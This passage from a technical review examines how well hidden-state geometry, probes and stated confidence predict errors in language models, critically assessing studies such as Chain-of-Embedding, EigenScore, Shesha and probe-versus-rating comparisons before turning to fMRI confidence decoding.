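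The replies to 20 of the unanswerable mathematics questions illustrate the difference. Llama made up an answer to 10, refused 5 and partly answered the other 5. Qwen also made up 10 answers but refused 7. Two questions, about the prime after the largest prime and the value of π for a square, had the greatest distances in both models. Qwen correctly refused them, and Llama made up answers. The large distances correctly flagged both questions but did not predict which model would get them wrong. Only one person judged the replies, and nobody has checked those judgements.

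The labels are also debatable. Jupiter has a definite number of known moons at any given time, so a model with a recent count could answer that question. A score that flags the question may be responding to the answer's dependence on current information. That is useful to detect, but it doesn't mean the question has no answer.

### The path an answer takes through the layers

Other measures wait until the model has answered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, began with an analogy to people, whose quick, intuitive judgements can lead them astray where slower deliberation would not. They guessed that a model's hidden states might likewise take a different route through the layers when its answer is wrong. Their method, Chain-of-Embedding, needs only one answer:

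1. At each layer, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. A model with L layers gives L + 1 points, from h₀ (the input to the first layer) to h_L.
2. For each step from one point to the next, measure the length of the step, M, and the angle between the two vectors, A.
3. Divide each length by the direct distance from the first point to the last, and each angle by the angle between the first vector and the last.
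4. Subtract the scaled angle from the scaled length, and average over the steps.

The result is the score called CoE-R:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [M(h_l, h_{l+1}) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(h_l, h_{l+1}) / A(h₀, h_L)]

In a two-dimensional example with two steps, the path starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 2), a direct distance of 2.236 and an angle of 90°. If the path runs straight through (0.5, 1), the scaled lengths and the scaled angles both average 0.5, so the score is 0. If it goes through (2, 2) instead, the steps have lengths 2.236 and 2, and the scaled lengths average 0.947. The angles are 45° each, so their scaled average is still 0.5 and the score rises to 0.447. A higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be right.

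A second version, CoE-C, is less sensitive to a single extreme value. It treats each step as an arrow of length M at angle A, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the average. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel, so CoE-C responds to how much the angles differ from one another, not to how large they are. For example, two steps of length 1 average to a length of 0.87 if their angles are 10° and 70°, but to a length of 1 if both angles are 40° or both are 70°.

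The table shows AUROCs on mathematics for six of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested. Token entropy had the best average of the ten earlier methods in their comparison.

| Model | Token entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
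| Llama3-70B | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In these six models, CoE-C's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 higher than token entropy's, a useful gain for a calculation that takes milliseconds once the hidden states are available. The gain is smaller than the plots of the same features suggest. For Qwen2-7B on mathematics, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap a good deal, although Wang and colleagues describe the model's features for the two groups as not overlapping. Each AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so the path may partly reflect how hard a question is.

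The researchers used labels to design the scores. They compared right and wrong answers from Qwen2-7B on four question sets, found that right answers took longer paths with smaller changes of angle, and built the scores to match. All four sets then appeared in the main tests. The pattern carried over to most of the other models, but on Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.38. A user with no labelled answers could not have detected this reversal.

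### How widely repeated answers spread

*INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, which assumes that a model's answers scatter when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A researcher samples K answers to one question and takes a hidden-state vector for each. The vectors form a cloud, and the eigenvalues λ of its covariance matrix are the variances along the cloud's main axes. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms:

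EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

If a cloud has two main axes with a variance of 1 along each, the score is 0. If the answers lie closer together and each variance is 0.01, the score is −4.6. A higher score means the answers are more spread out, which gives more reason to suspect an error. The calculation also needs a small added constant because zero has no finite logarithm.

EigenScore resembles semantic entropy, but it doesn't need a second model to group the answers by meaning. "Volvo" and "The maker is Volvo" should have similar hidden states, so they should add little to the spread that EigenScore measures. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

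EigenScore did poorly in the mathematics tests by Wang and colleagues, with AUROCs from 0.36 to 0.63 and an average of 0.48. This may not be a fair test of the idea, because *INSIDE* presents the score as a measure of errors in knowledge, and two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods. The spread among solutions would then reflect the choice of method as well as doubt about the result.

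Local intrinsic dimension takes another approach to spread. It estimates how many independent directions the hidden states around one answer can vary in, even if the space has thousands of axes. The estimate comes from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance:

d = ln(N₂ / N₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neighbours within distances r₁ and r₂. If an answer has 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 20 within a distance of 2, the neighbours lie roughly along a line, and d is 1. If it instead has 40 within a distance of 2, they spread over a surface, and d is 2. The assumption is that wrong answers lie in regions with more dimensions than right answers do.

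This calculation uses no correctness labels, but it needs other answers to act as neighbours, and the estimate depends on which answers the researcher includes. Mixing subjects could raise the estimated dimension around a correct answer. The estimate isn't comparable with the two to eight dimensions in *The Confidence Manifold*, because it counts every direction in which nearby answers vary, not only those that separate right answers from wrong ones.

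### Following written reasoning from outside

All of these measures need access to hidden states. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) used only text in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, so they could test two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model a multiple-choice question without its options and had it write out its reasoning four times. They then split the reasoning into overlapping 30-word windows and used a separate embedding model to turn each window and each of the four options into a vector.

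The score comes from the second-to-last window. Its cosine distance to each option, averaged over the four pieces of reasoning, gives distances D₁ to D₄. The method picks the nearest option and computes its confidence in that pick as:

confidence = exp(β · D_pick) / Σⱼ exp(β · Dⱼ)

The slope β is negative, so nearer options get higher scores. With β = −25 and distances of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40, the confidence in the nearest option is 0.60. If the other three distances were all 0.31, the confidence would be only 0.30, even though the nearest option is no further away.

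On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.82 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 0.71 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude. The Gemini figure for GPQA covers only 117 of the 198 questions, because the researchers dropped any question where they could not extract a short answer from every piece of reasoning. Differences in reasoning length explained almost none of the result.

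This method is not quite label-free, since Boubnovski Martell and colleagues fitted β on questions with known answers. The score also applies to the option nearest to the reasoning, which may not be the answer the model would state. In a wider set of tests, the nearest option matched the model's most common answer on 94% of questions, so the difference seldom mattered there.

The choice of window matters more. They used the second-to-last window because the last one often states the answer, so they expected the last window to lie close to the model's chosen answer, whether right or wrong. On GPQA, the slope reversed in the last window for both models, so options further away were more likely to be right. But their explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Gemini's most common answer was right on 78% of the questions they kept. If its last window lay closest to that answer, the nearest option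 should have been right about as often, but it was right on only 21% of a larger set of questions. The reversal did not occur on the other two question sets, and its cause is still uncertain.

The method also needs candidate answers from outside the model to measure against. When the researchers replaced the supplied options with the model's own short answers or the end of its reasoning, the AUROCs on GPQA fell to between 0.32 and 0.48. For open questions, they had another model propose candidates, and the distance-based score had a median AUROC of about 0.67.

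Distance-based scores have particular trouble detecting errors when none of the samples considers the right answer, because the reasoning may settle firmly near a wrong one. Across all six combinations of model and question set, these scores assigned higher confidence to such errors than to errors where at least one sample had raised the right answer. Measuring confidence by agreement among the samples had the same problem.

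### The margin between two candidates

A related score uses the geometric margin, the difference between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest candidates. A wide margin suggests that the reasoning favours one answer. But factors unrelated to the reasoning can also affect the distances. One option may share more words with the question, or the four options may lie very close together.

To control for this, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues measured the same margin using reasoning about unrelated questions. They subtracted the average of those margins and divided by their standard deviation:

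adjusted margin = (D_second − D_nearest − μ) / σ

If the margin is 0.05, and margins from unrelated reasoning average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the adjusted margin is 3. The same 0.05 would be unremarkable on a question where unrelated reasoning also gave about 0.05.

This test replaced the option texts with short paragraphs that another model had written in favour of each option. The adjusted margin predicted whether Gemini's most common answer was right with AUROCs of 0.86 on MedQA, 0.75 on GPQA and 0.72 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the wider tests, when both were used to predict whether the same chosen answer was right, a margin also beat the share of votes by a median of 0.06. Because the answer was the same, the geometry's advantage in this comparison could not have come from picking a different one.

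These results are still preliminary. Each test used about 200 multiple-choice questions. When the researchers changed the embedding model, the advantage of the distance-based score over votes among eight samples fell to a median of 0.027 and disappeared in one of six tests. Llama 3.3 70B was much weaker on GPQA, and its distance-based score on that set was close to chance, at 0.54.

### The stability of a whole model's geometry

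Some label-free measures describe a model's representations of a whole set of inputs rather than judging a single question or answer. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduced one called Shesha, which gives one number for the whole set. It measures whether the same inputs are similar to each other in different parts of the vectors.

The calculation splits the entries of every vector at random into two halves. Within each half, it computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs, which gives two distance matrices. It then correlates the two sets of distances by rank and averages the result over 30 random splits:

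Shesha = average of ρ(distances from half A, distances from half B)

Three inputs form three pairs. If the distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 in half A and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 in half B, both halves put the pairs in the same order and the correlation is 1. If the distances in half B are instead 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1.

Shesha depends on the choice of axes as well as the geometry. Rotating all the vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them but changes which information falls in which half of the features. In one demonstration, such a rotation reduced Shesha from 0.903 to nearly zero. Shesha is therefore most relevant when someone plans to use only some of a model's features.

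A model with low stability can still perform well. Raju measured the stability of 170 image models on six datasets. The DINOv2 family was in the bottom quarter on five of them, yet it ranked first or second on three by an estimate of how well its features serve new tasks. Stability also had no consistent relation to how well a model's features held up when the images were corrupted.

### Predicting control and detecting drift

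*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) tests two practical uses, one of which is predicting how strongly a model will respond to steering. For this, Raju added a supervised variant of Shesha that compares a model's distance matrix with an ideal one based on labels, in which inputs from the same class are close and inputs from different classes are far apart.

The experiments used sentence-embedding models, which do not generate text. Raju trained a probe to classify the sentences, moved their vectors along the probe's direction by various amounts, and used the largest drop in the probe's accuracy as the measure of steerability. The table shows the rank correlation between each version of Shesha and this measure.

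| Task | Models | Supervised variant | Label-free version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences, positive or negative | 69 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SST-2, sentiment of real sentences | 35 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 35 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The label-free version failed on real tasks. The paper gives two different values for its MNLI result, one of them 0.35, but neither was statistically significant. Real sentences vary in many ways besides sentiment, whereas the artificial sentences varied mainly in sentiment, so a measure of their overall structure also captured the structure relevant to the task.

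The supervised figures are less impressive than they look, because an ordinary measure of class separation had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95, although the supervised variant still added some predictive information. A probe that starts out more accurate also has more accuracy to lose, which could explain part of the relation. The result doesn't show that Shesha can predict whether steering will work on a chatbot, because a fall in a probe's accuracy is very different from a change in what a language model writes.

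The other use is to detect drift, meaning a change in a model's internal geometry after further training or damage. Raju computed a distance matrix before and after the change and took one minus the rank correlation between the two. This drift score needs no labels, but it doesn't split the features, so it measures something different from the stability score of the same name.

Across 23 pairs of models from before and after instruction training, the average drift score was 25.1%. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard way to compare two sets of representations, gave 12.9%. The two scores have different scales, so the higher one is not necessarily better. When Raju added increasing noise to 26 embedding models, the drift score crossed a 5% threshold before CKA did in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. The earlier crossings could also be partly due to the difference in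 scale.

Measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, the Shesha score and CKA were almost equally good at detecting drift from small changes to the models' weights (0.990 and 0.987). Both also tracked the loss of accuracy under noise about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. The evidence supports using the Shesha score to flag changes in a model, but gives little reason to prefer it to existing measures.

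None of these versions can score a single answer. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, Shesha gives one number for the whole set, so it can't identify the 30 wrong answers. A drift alarm may be a reason to test the model again, but finding the mistakes requires a measure that varies from answer to answer.

### Unusual, unstable and wrong

A question is unusual if it lies far from a reference set. A model's answers are unstable if they change from one attempt to the next. An answer is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. None of these properties guarantees another, as three cases illustrate.

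| Reply | Is the question unusual in form? | Do the answers vary? | Is the reply wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BMW", when asked who makes the Volvo B58 | no | mostly not | yes |
| "There is no largest prime", when asked for the prime after it | yes | no | no |
| a different French city each time, when asked to name one | no | yes | no |

A distance score could wrongly flag the prime number, and a spread score could wrongly flag the cities. Neither is likely to flag "BMW", the only mistake of the three. Shesha measures a different property, stability, but the two halves of a model's features can agree perfectly about which questions are similar even when the model gets many of them wrong.

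The properties often occur together. Models are likely to make more mistakes on unfamiliar material and to vary more when they are guessing, which is why label-free scores sometimes work. The relation should be weakest for popular misconceptions, which are familiar from the training text and may be repeated consistently. This may be why label-free baselines scored close to chance in *The Confidence Manifold*, where Cho and colleagues tested them mostly on such misconceptions.

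## Direct comparisons of internal signals and stated confidence

Most of the results so far come from testing either a model's stated confidence or a score from its hidden states, using different models and questions, so they can't show which better predicts a model's errors. Several studies from 2026 compare the two directly by taking both from the same model, and the internal score did better in most of them. In most cases, though, the researchers had trained the internal score on labelled examples and gave the stated confidence no such help.

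### Separate prompts for answering and rating

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miao and Ungar, examines how the direction that predicts a model's accuracy relates to the direction that predicts its stated confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. Most results are for the base versions, which were not trained to follow instructions.

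The researchers used three prompts. The first asks the model only to solve a problem. The second asks it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve the problem, and tells it not to try. The third, the joint prompt, asks for the rating and then the solution. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

They then fitted two ridge regressions at every layer. One used hidden states from the answer-only prompt to predict the model's accuracy on a question, and the other used hidden states from the rating-only prompt to predict the rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, R² (the share of variation explained) on test questions reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine between the two sets of weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

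Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its own accuracy but fails to use it when it produces a confidence score. The accuracy probe is their evidence that the information exists, but the claim that the model fails to use it rests largely on the angle between the two directions, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a cosine near zero can show

The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.02, ignoring sign. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore roughly what two unrelated directions would give. But Ying and colleagues showed, for probes trained on different datasets, that directions with a cosine near zero can still give similar scores.

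Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, x and y, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. One probe reads x, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads y, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is 0, but the two scores correlate at 0.8, and Ying and colleagues' variance-weighted cosine would also be 0.8.

Miao and Ungar recognised that comparing single directions might miss shared structure, so they extracted ten directions for each target and ran four further analyses. Two of these have the same weakness as the cosine. In the first, the average angle between the two sets of directions was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets. In the second, deleting the accuracy directions from the hidden states left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its R², and deleting the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. But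 in the two-entry example, x and y are at right angles and deleting x leaves y intact, so both tests would show complete separation even though the scores correlate at 0.8.

The other two analyses answer the objection because they account for how the hidden states vary. The researchers looked for the combination of accuracy directions and the combination of confidence directions that correlated most strongly with each other. That correlation never exceeded 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers. When they predicted each target from the other target's directions, R² was no higher than 0.056. In the two-entry example, the correlation would be 0.8 and R² would be 0.64.

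The two signals therefore seem only weakly related. However, the accuracy directions in these analyses explained less than a third of the variation in accuracy, well below the main probe's 0.55, so a better accuracy probe might overlap more with confidence. The result is also less surprising than the geometry suggests. If one probe predicts accuracy fairly well and another predicts ratings very well, their scores will be about as weakly related as accuracy and ratings are themselves. Comparing the ratings with the accuracy of the answers would have shown much the same thing without any probes.

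### Joining the two tasks

To test whether the relation depends on the prompt, Miao and Ungar also computed the two directions as differences of means, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 with the rating-only prompt, but it was negative with the joint prompt, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign of confidence.

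These cosines aren't comparable with the earlier figure of 0.04, because the cosine depends on how one computes the directions. In the two-entry example, the difference of means points along (1, 0.8) for x and (0.8, 1) for y, so their cosine is 0.98, while the other method gives 0 on the same data. Hidden states also vary mostly along a few directions, and two differences of means can both lie close to one of these. Their cosine can then be large and of either sign even if the two properties have little to do with each other.

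The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning causes the reversal. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, so both precede any written reasoning. The reversal is a response to different instructions. It may reflect preparation for solving the problem, but Miao and Ungar did not test this.

### Steering a rating towards the probe's estimate

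Miao and Ungar next looked for a way to change the rating. They added various notes to the rating-only prompt, including an instruction to give most problems a confidence below 20. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across all questions.

Adding this vector while Mistral-7B wrote its ratings on mathematics problems raised the average rating from 64.7 to 99.0, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1. A vector learned from mathematics also shifted ratings on other subjects, although only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. However, the vector may not represent the model's assessment of its own ability. Some of the notes included instructions about which numbers to use, so the vector may partly represent compliance with such instructions.

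They then combined the vector with the accuracy probe in two stages. The probe first estimates the model's accuracy on a question, and a mapping learned from separate labelled questions calibrates the estimate. A second mapping gives the steering strength that produces that number on average. The researchers steer the model by that amount and take the mean of 50 ratings. The table shows the ECE on mathematics problems.

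| Model | Ordinary ratings | Steered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The steered ratings are much better calibrated, but they reflect the probe's estimate, which the researchers obtained from labelled answers. Someone with access to the probe could show its estimate next to the answer without steering the rating. The researchers also didn't calibrate the ordinary ratings, and doing so might have removed much of their error. Miao and Ungar reported no AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the steered ratings separate problems the model can solve from those it can't.

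### Equal ranking and unequal calibration

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting, has the same imbalance. Its main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to predict news events. One question was where a rapper's first court hearing would take place. Most prompts included news articles, and the instructions explained a scoring rule that rewarded accurate confidence.

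The probe combined hidden states from across the prompt and the model's written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues trained it on separate questions, with each forecast labeled right or wrong. They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models from the GLM family, without changing the models.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
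| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

In the forecasting model, the probe and the stated confidence ranked about 3,000 answers equally well, and the probe was better only in calibration. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A user with labelled forecasts could correct this overconfidence by remapping the stated values. The probe was trained on labels of this kind, but the stated confidence in this comparison was not.

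Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence in a test on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to give calibrated ratings. Recalibration removed the probe's advantage in calibration, giving the ratings an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a score based on token probabilities.

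The probe also ranked answers better in the two GLM models. Some of that lead may have come from the written reasoning, because the models sometimes drafted an answer or a probability there before the point where the probe stopped reading. When the researchers excluded those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 in GLM-4.7-Flash, though the GLM-4.7-Flash estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

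The internal and stated signals in the forecasting model were clearly related, unlike the two directions in Qwen2.5-7B. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a real news article or inserted a misleading one, the probe's estimate and the stated confidence moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, confidence ratings were almost the same whether or not the model reasoned before answering, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. Reasoning evidently doesn't disturb stated confidence in every model, although this one had special training and a different task.

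### Errors planted in earlier steps

A probe and a rating can also disagree because they measure different things. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers instead of multiplying them, and let the model continue. From 500 problems they made 1,400 versions, 900 with a planted error. They tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning.

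A probe distinguished corrupted from clean conversations with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model, while the best signal from token probabilities reached 0.694. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the ratings took only two values, and answers rated high were wrong about as often as answers rated low.

The probe had learned to detect a planted error in an earlier step, while the rating was about the model's own answer. Goel and colleagues did not ask the models whether an earlier step looked wrong, so the experiment can't show that the models would have failed to report it, although the title suggests that they knew about the errors and didn't mention them.

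The researchers tested whether the probe could predict when a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, so it was no more useful than the ratings for predicting failure. The hidden states may still contain this information, because the researchers reused the error-detecting probe instead of training a new one on failures. There were also few failures to predict, since a case counted only if the model solved the clean version of the problem, and the models solved at most 31% of those.

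The near-perfect detection may also depend on surface features of the text. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, Goel and colleagues averaged the prompt's token vectors before the first layer, when the model has not yet computed anything from them. A probe on this average already had an AUROC of about 0.91. The words and numbers alone must therefore have been enough to detect most of the planted errors, perhaps because the wrong values stood out from the fixed sets of numbers used to create the problems.

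The researchers also trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case, so the probe had not just memorised features specific to each type. The test can't rule out that the probe relies on surface features that several types share.

### Signals that move apart during a conversation

Stated confidence and internal scores can also respond differently to what a user says. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked several models short factual questions and then sent one of four follow-up messages. The user asked again, agreed, challenged the answer and offered a wrong one, or challenged it and offered the right one. The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a set of 200 trivia questions on which Tran took all four of these measures before and after the follow-up:

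| Measure | Response to the follow-up |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same or rose |
| Average token probability of the answer | often rose in the same conversations |
| P(True) | barely moved, but fell by 0.85 on average when the user talked the model out of a right answer |
| Probe trained on first answers | rose when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one |

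After the model was simply asked to answer again, 81 answers were still wrong. They covered 80 different questions, and the probe's score had risen for 79 of them. Tran argues that the probe tracks whether the model keeps an answer, not whether the answer is true. Kumaran found that stated confidence is similarly linked to commitment.

A failure to transfer could also explain the probe's behaviour. It was trained to predict correctness from first answers, and Tran then applied it unchanged to answers that came after a longer conversation and often repeated the first. The longer conversation or the repetition could shift the hidden states and raise the score without any change in the model's estimate of its accuracy. When Tran tested the probe on questions it had not been trained on, the pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B but not in four other models. There was some support for it in Llama-3-8B after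 that model's answers were cleaned up.

Tran infers that measures cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation. This is too strong if it means that no common estimate exists, since two thermometers can disagree about a room's temperature because one is in the sun. The disagreement does show that at least some of the measures respond to something other than confidence, such as the number of turns. It can also change the result of a comparison. One follow-up message improved the ECE of stated confidence, worsened that of token probability and did not change that of P(True).

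### Good information behind a bad cut-off

A model's answers can look uninformative even when its output contains most of what a probe can find. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

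Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half the trials. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument absent from its training data. Villuri and colleagues also measured the answer margin, which is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO just before it answers. The margin requires no probe or training, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model's output scores therefore carried much of this information too, even though its answer never changed.

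When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES if the margin is above zero. Suppose the margins are 5 and 6 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 4 for two invalid ones. The model answers YES to all four, but a cut-off of 4.5 would classify every one correctly. The real margins for valid and invalid conclusions overlapped, but changing the cut-off still raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers got the same result with a cut-off learned on other forms of argument and with one set at the median margin, which requires no labels if half the conclusions are known to be valid. The probe was right 89.8% of the time.

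In larger models, the probe barely improved on the margin. Its AUROC was 0.989 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.979 and 0.980 for the margin. The probe helped more on a task about an ant moving around a grid, where wrong final positions looked as plausible as right ones. For short paths, Qwen3-0.6B's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. For longer paths, both were close to chance, probably because the model could not determine the ant's final position.

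This test has three possible outcomes. If the margin ranks answers well, a better cut-off is enough. If only the probe ranks them well, internal access is worthwhile. If neither does, there may be no information to recover, at least with a linear probe.

Villuri and colleagues tested yes-or-no answers rather than confidence ratings, but a similar diagnosis applies to ratings. Eternis-Forecaster's ratings ranked answers as well as the probe did and only needed rescaling.

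When models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the AUROC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the hidden states. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which a reader could have recognised without a probe.

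### Three measures on the same answers

Ghosh and colleagues came closest to an even comparison. They had stated confidence, agreement among samples and a probe score for each of the 842 questions, and they calibrated all three measures with labelled examples. With ten bins, the probe was no better calibrated than stated confidence, but it had better resolution, which the Brier score also takes into account.

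The Brier score is the average squared difference between a confidence value and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Apart from small effects of binning, it breaks down as follows:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of answers that are right, which was 28% here, so it was 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Resolution cannot be higher than this.

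| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Share of the maximum resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

On these answers, the probe was more informative than stated confidence. Agreement among samples was the most informative, but it took about ten times as much computation. The comparison may understate how informative the hidden states can be, because Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict disagreement among the samples rather than correctness.

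The figure for stated confidence may overstate how well it works. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each measure separately for each model and question set, so the calibrated scores also reflect how hard each set was. Calibration raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe score across the test questions from 0.086 to 0.83, and they attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. These differences probably also account for some of the resolution in the table.

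Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five phrases, and for a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The comparison on 842 questions used the five phrases, and another format could have given a different result.

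### Conditions for a fair comparison

The studies differ most in who received labels and in what those labels recorded.

| Study | Labels used to train the probe | Labels used to adjust the model's own report | Other measures for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | accuracy over repeated attempts | none | token probability, ratings combined from several prompts |
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasts | correctness | none | length of reasoning, for one model |
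| Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics | correctness | correctness | token probability |
| Goel and colleagues | planted errors | none | six signals from token probabilities |
| Tran | correctness of first answers | none | token probability, P(True) |
| Villuri and colleagues | validity of the conclusion | validity, for one cut-off | text-only measures |
| Ghosh and colleagues | disagreement among samples | correctness | agreement among samples, words of the question |

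Researchers who train a probe on labelled answers should use the same answers to calibrate the ratings. Otherwise, comparing the probe with the raw ratings measures the value of the labels as well as the value of internal access. For users without labels, the relevant comparison is between raw ratings and a geometric score that needs no labels.

For a fair comparison, the internal signal and the stated confidence should predict the same thing, usually whether the model's own answer is right. They should also have the same information available, because whichever measure is taken later has an advantage. For example, a probe that reads the finished reasoning has more information than a rating the model gave before it started.

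Comparing the best of many probes with ratings from a single prompt also favours the probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at 36 layers, with three ways of combining tokens and seven stopping points, or 756 combinations in all. They appear to have chosen the main probe from results on the test questions, which would slightly inflate its score. A fair test would try several prompts as well, and would choose both the probe and the prompt using questions excluded from the final result.

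Researchers also need to compare the probe with baselines that use no hidden states, including token probabilities, the words of the question and visible features of the answer. If one of these does as well as the probe, internal access has added nothing useful. The result should also hold on several kinds of question, including some not used in training, because the choice of questions can decide the outcome. For example, one probe far outperformed P(True) on TruthfulQA but not on ordinary question sets.

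## Reading confidence from brain activity

Neuroscientists train decoders to predict confidence from brain activity, much as other researchers train probes on the hidden states of language models. Both groups face a similar problem. People tend to be more confident when they are right, so a pattern of brain activity that seems to reflect confidence may reflect accuracy instead. Some brain experiments deal with this better than most studies of language models because the researchers held accuracy constant or changed confidence directly.

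### How multivoxel pattern analysis works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity after a delay of several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, often about 3 millimetres on each side, and records one number per voxel about every two seconds. Each number reflects the combined activity of the many neurons in that voxel.

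Multivoxel pattern analysis treats the numbers from many voxels as a single pattern. *Canonical template tracking* describes each pattern as a point in a high-dimensional space with one axis per voxel, just as a hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per entry. To decode confidence, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Scan a person over many trials, in each of which the person makes a judgement and rates their confidence in it.
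2. Estimate the activity of every voxel in a chosen brain region for each trial, or for each group of similar trials, allowing for the delay in the blood signal.
3. Label each pattern as high or low confidence, according to the person's own rating.
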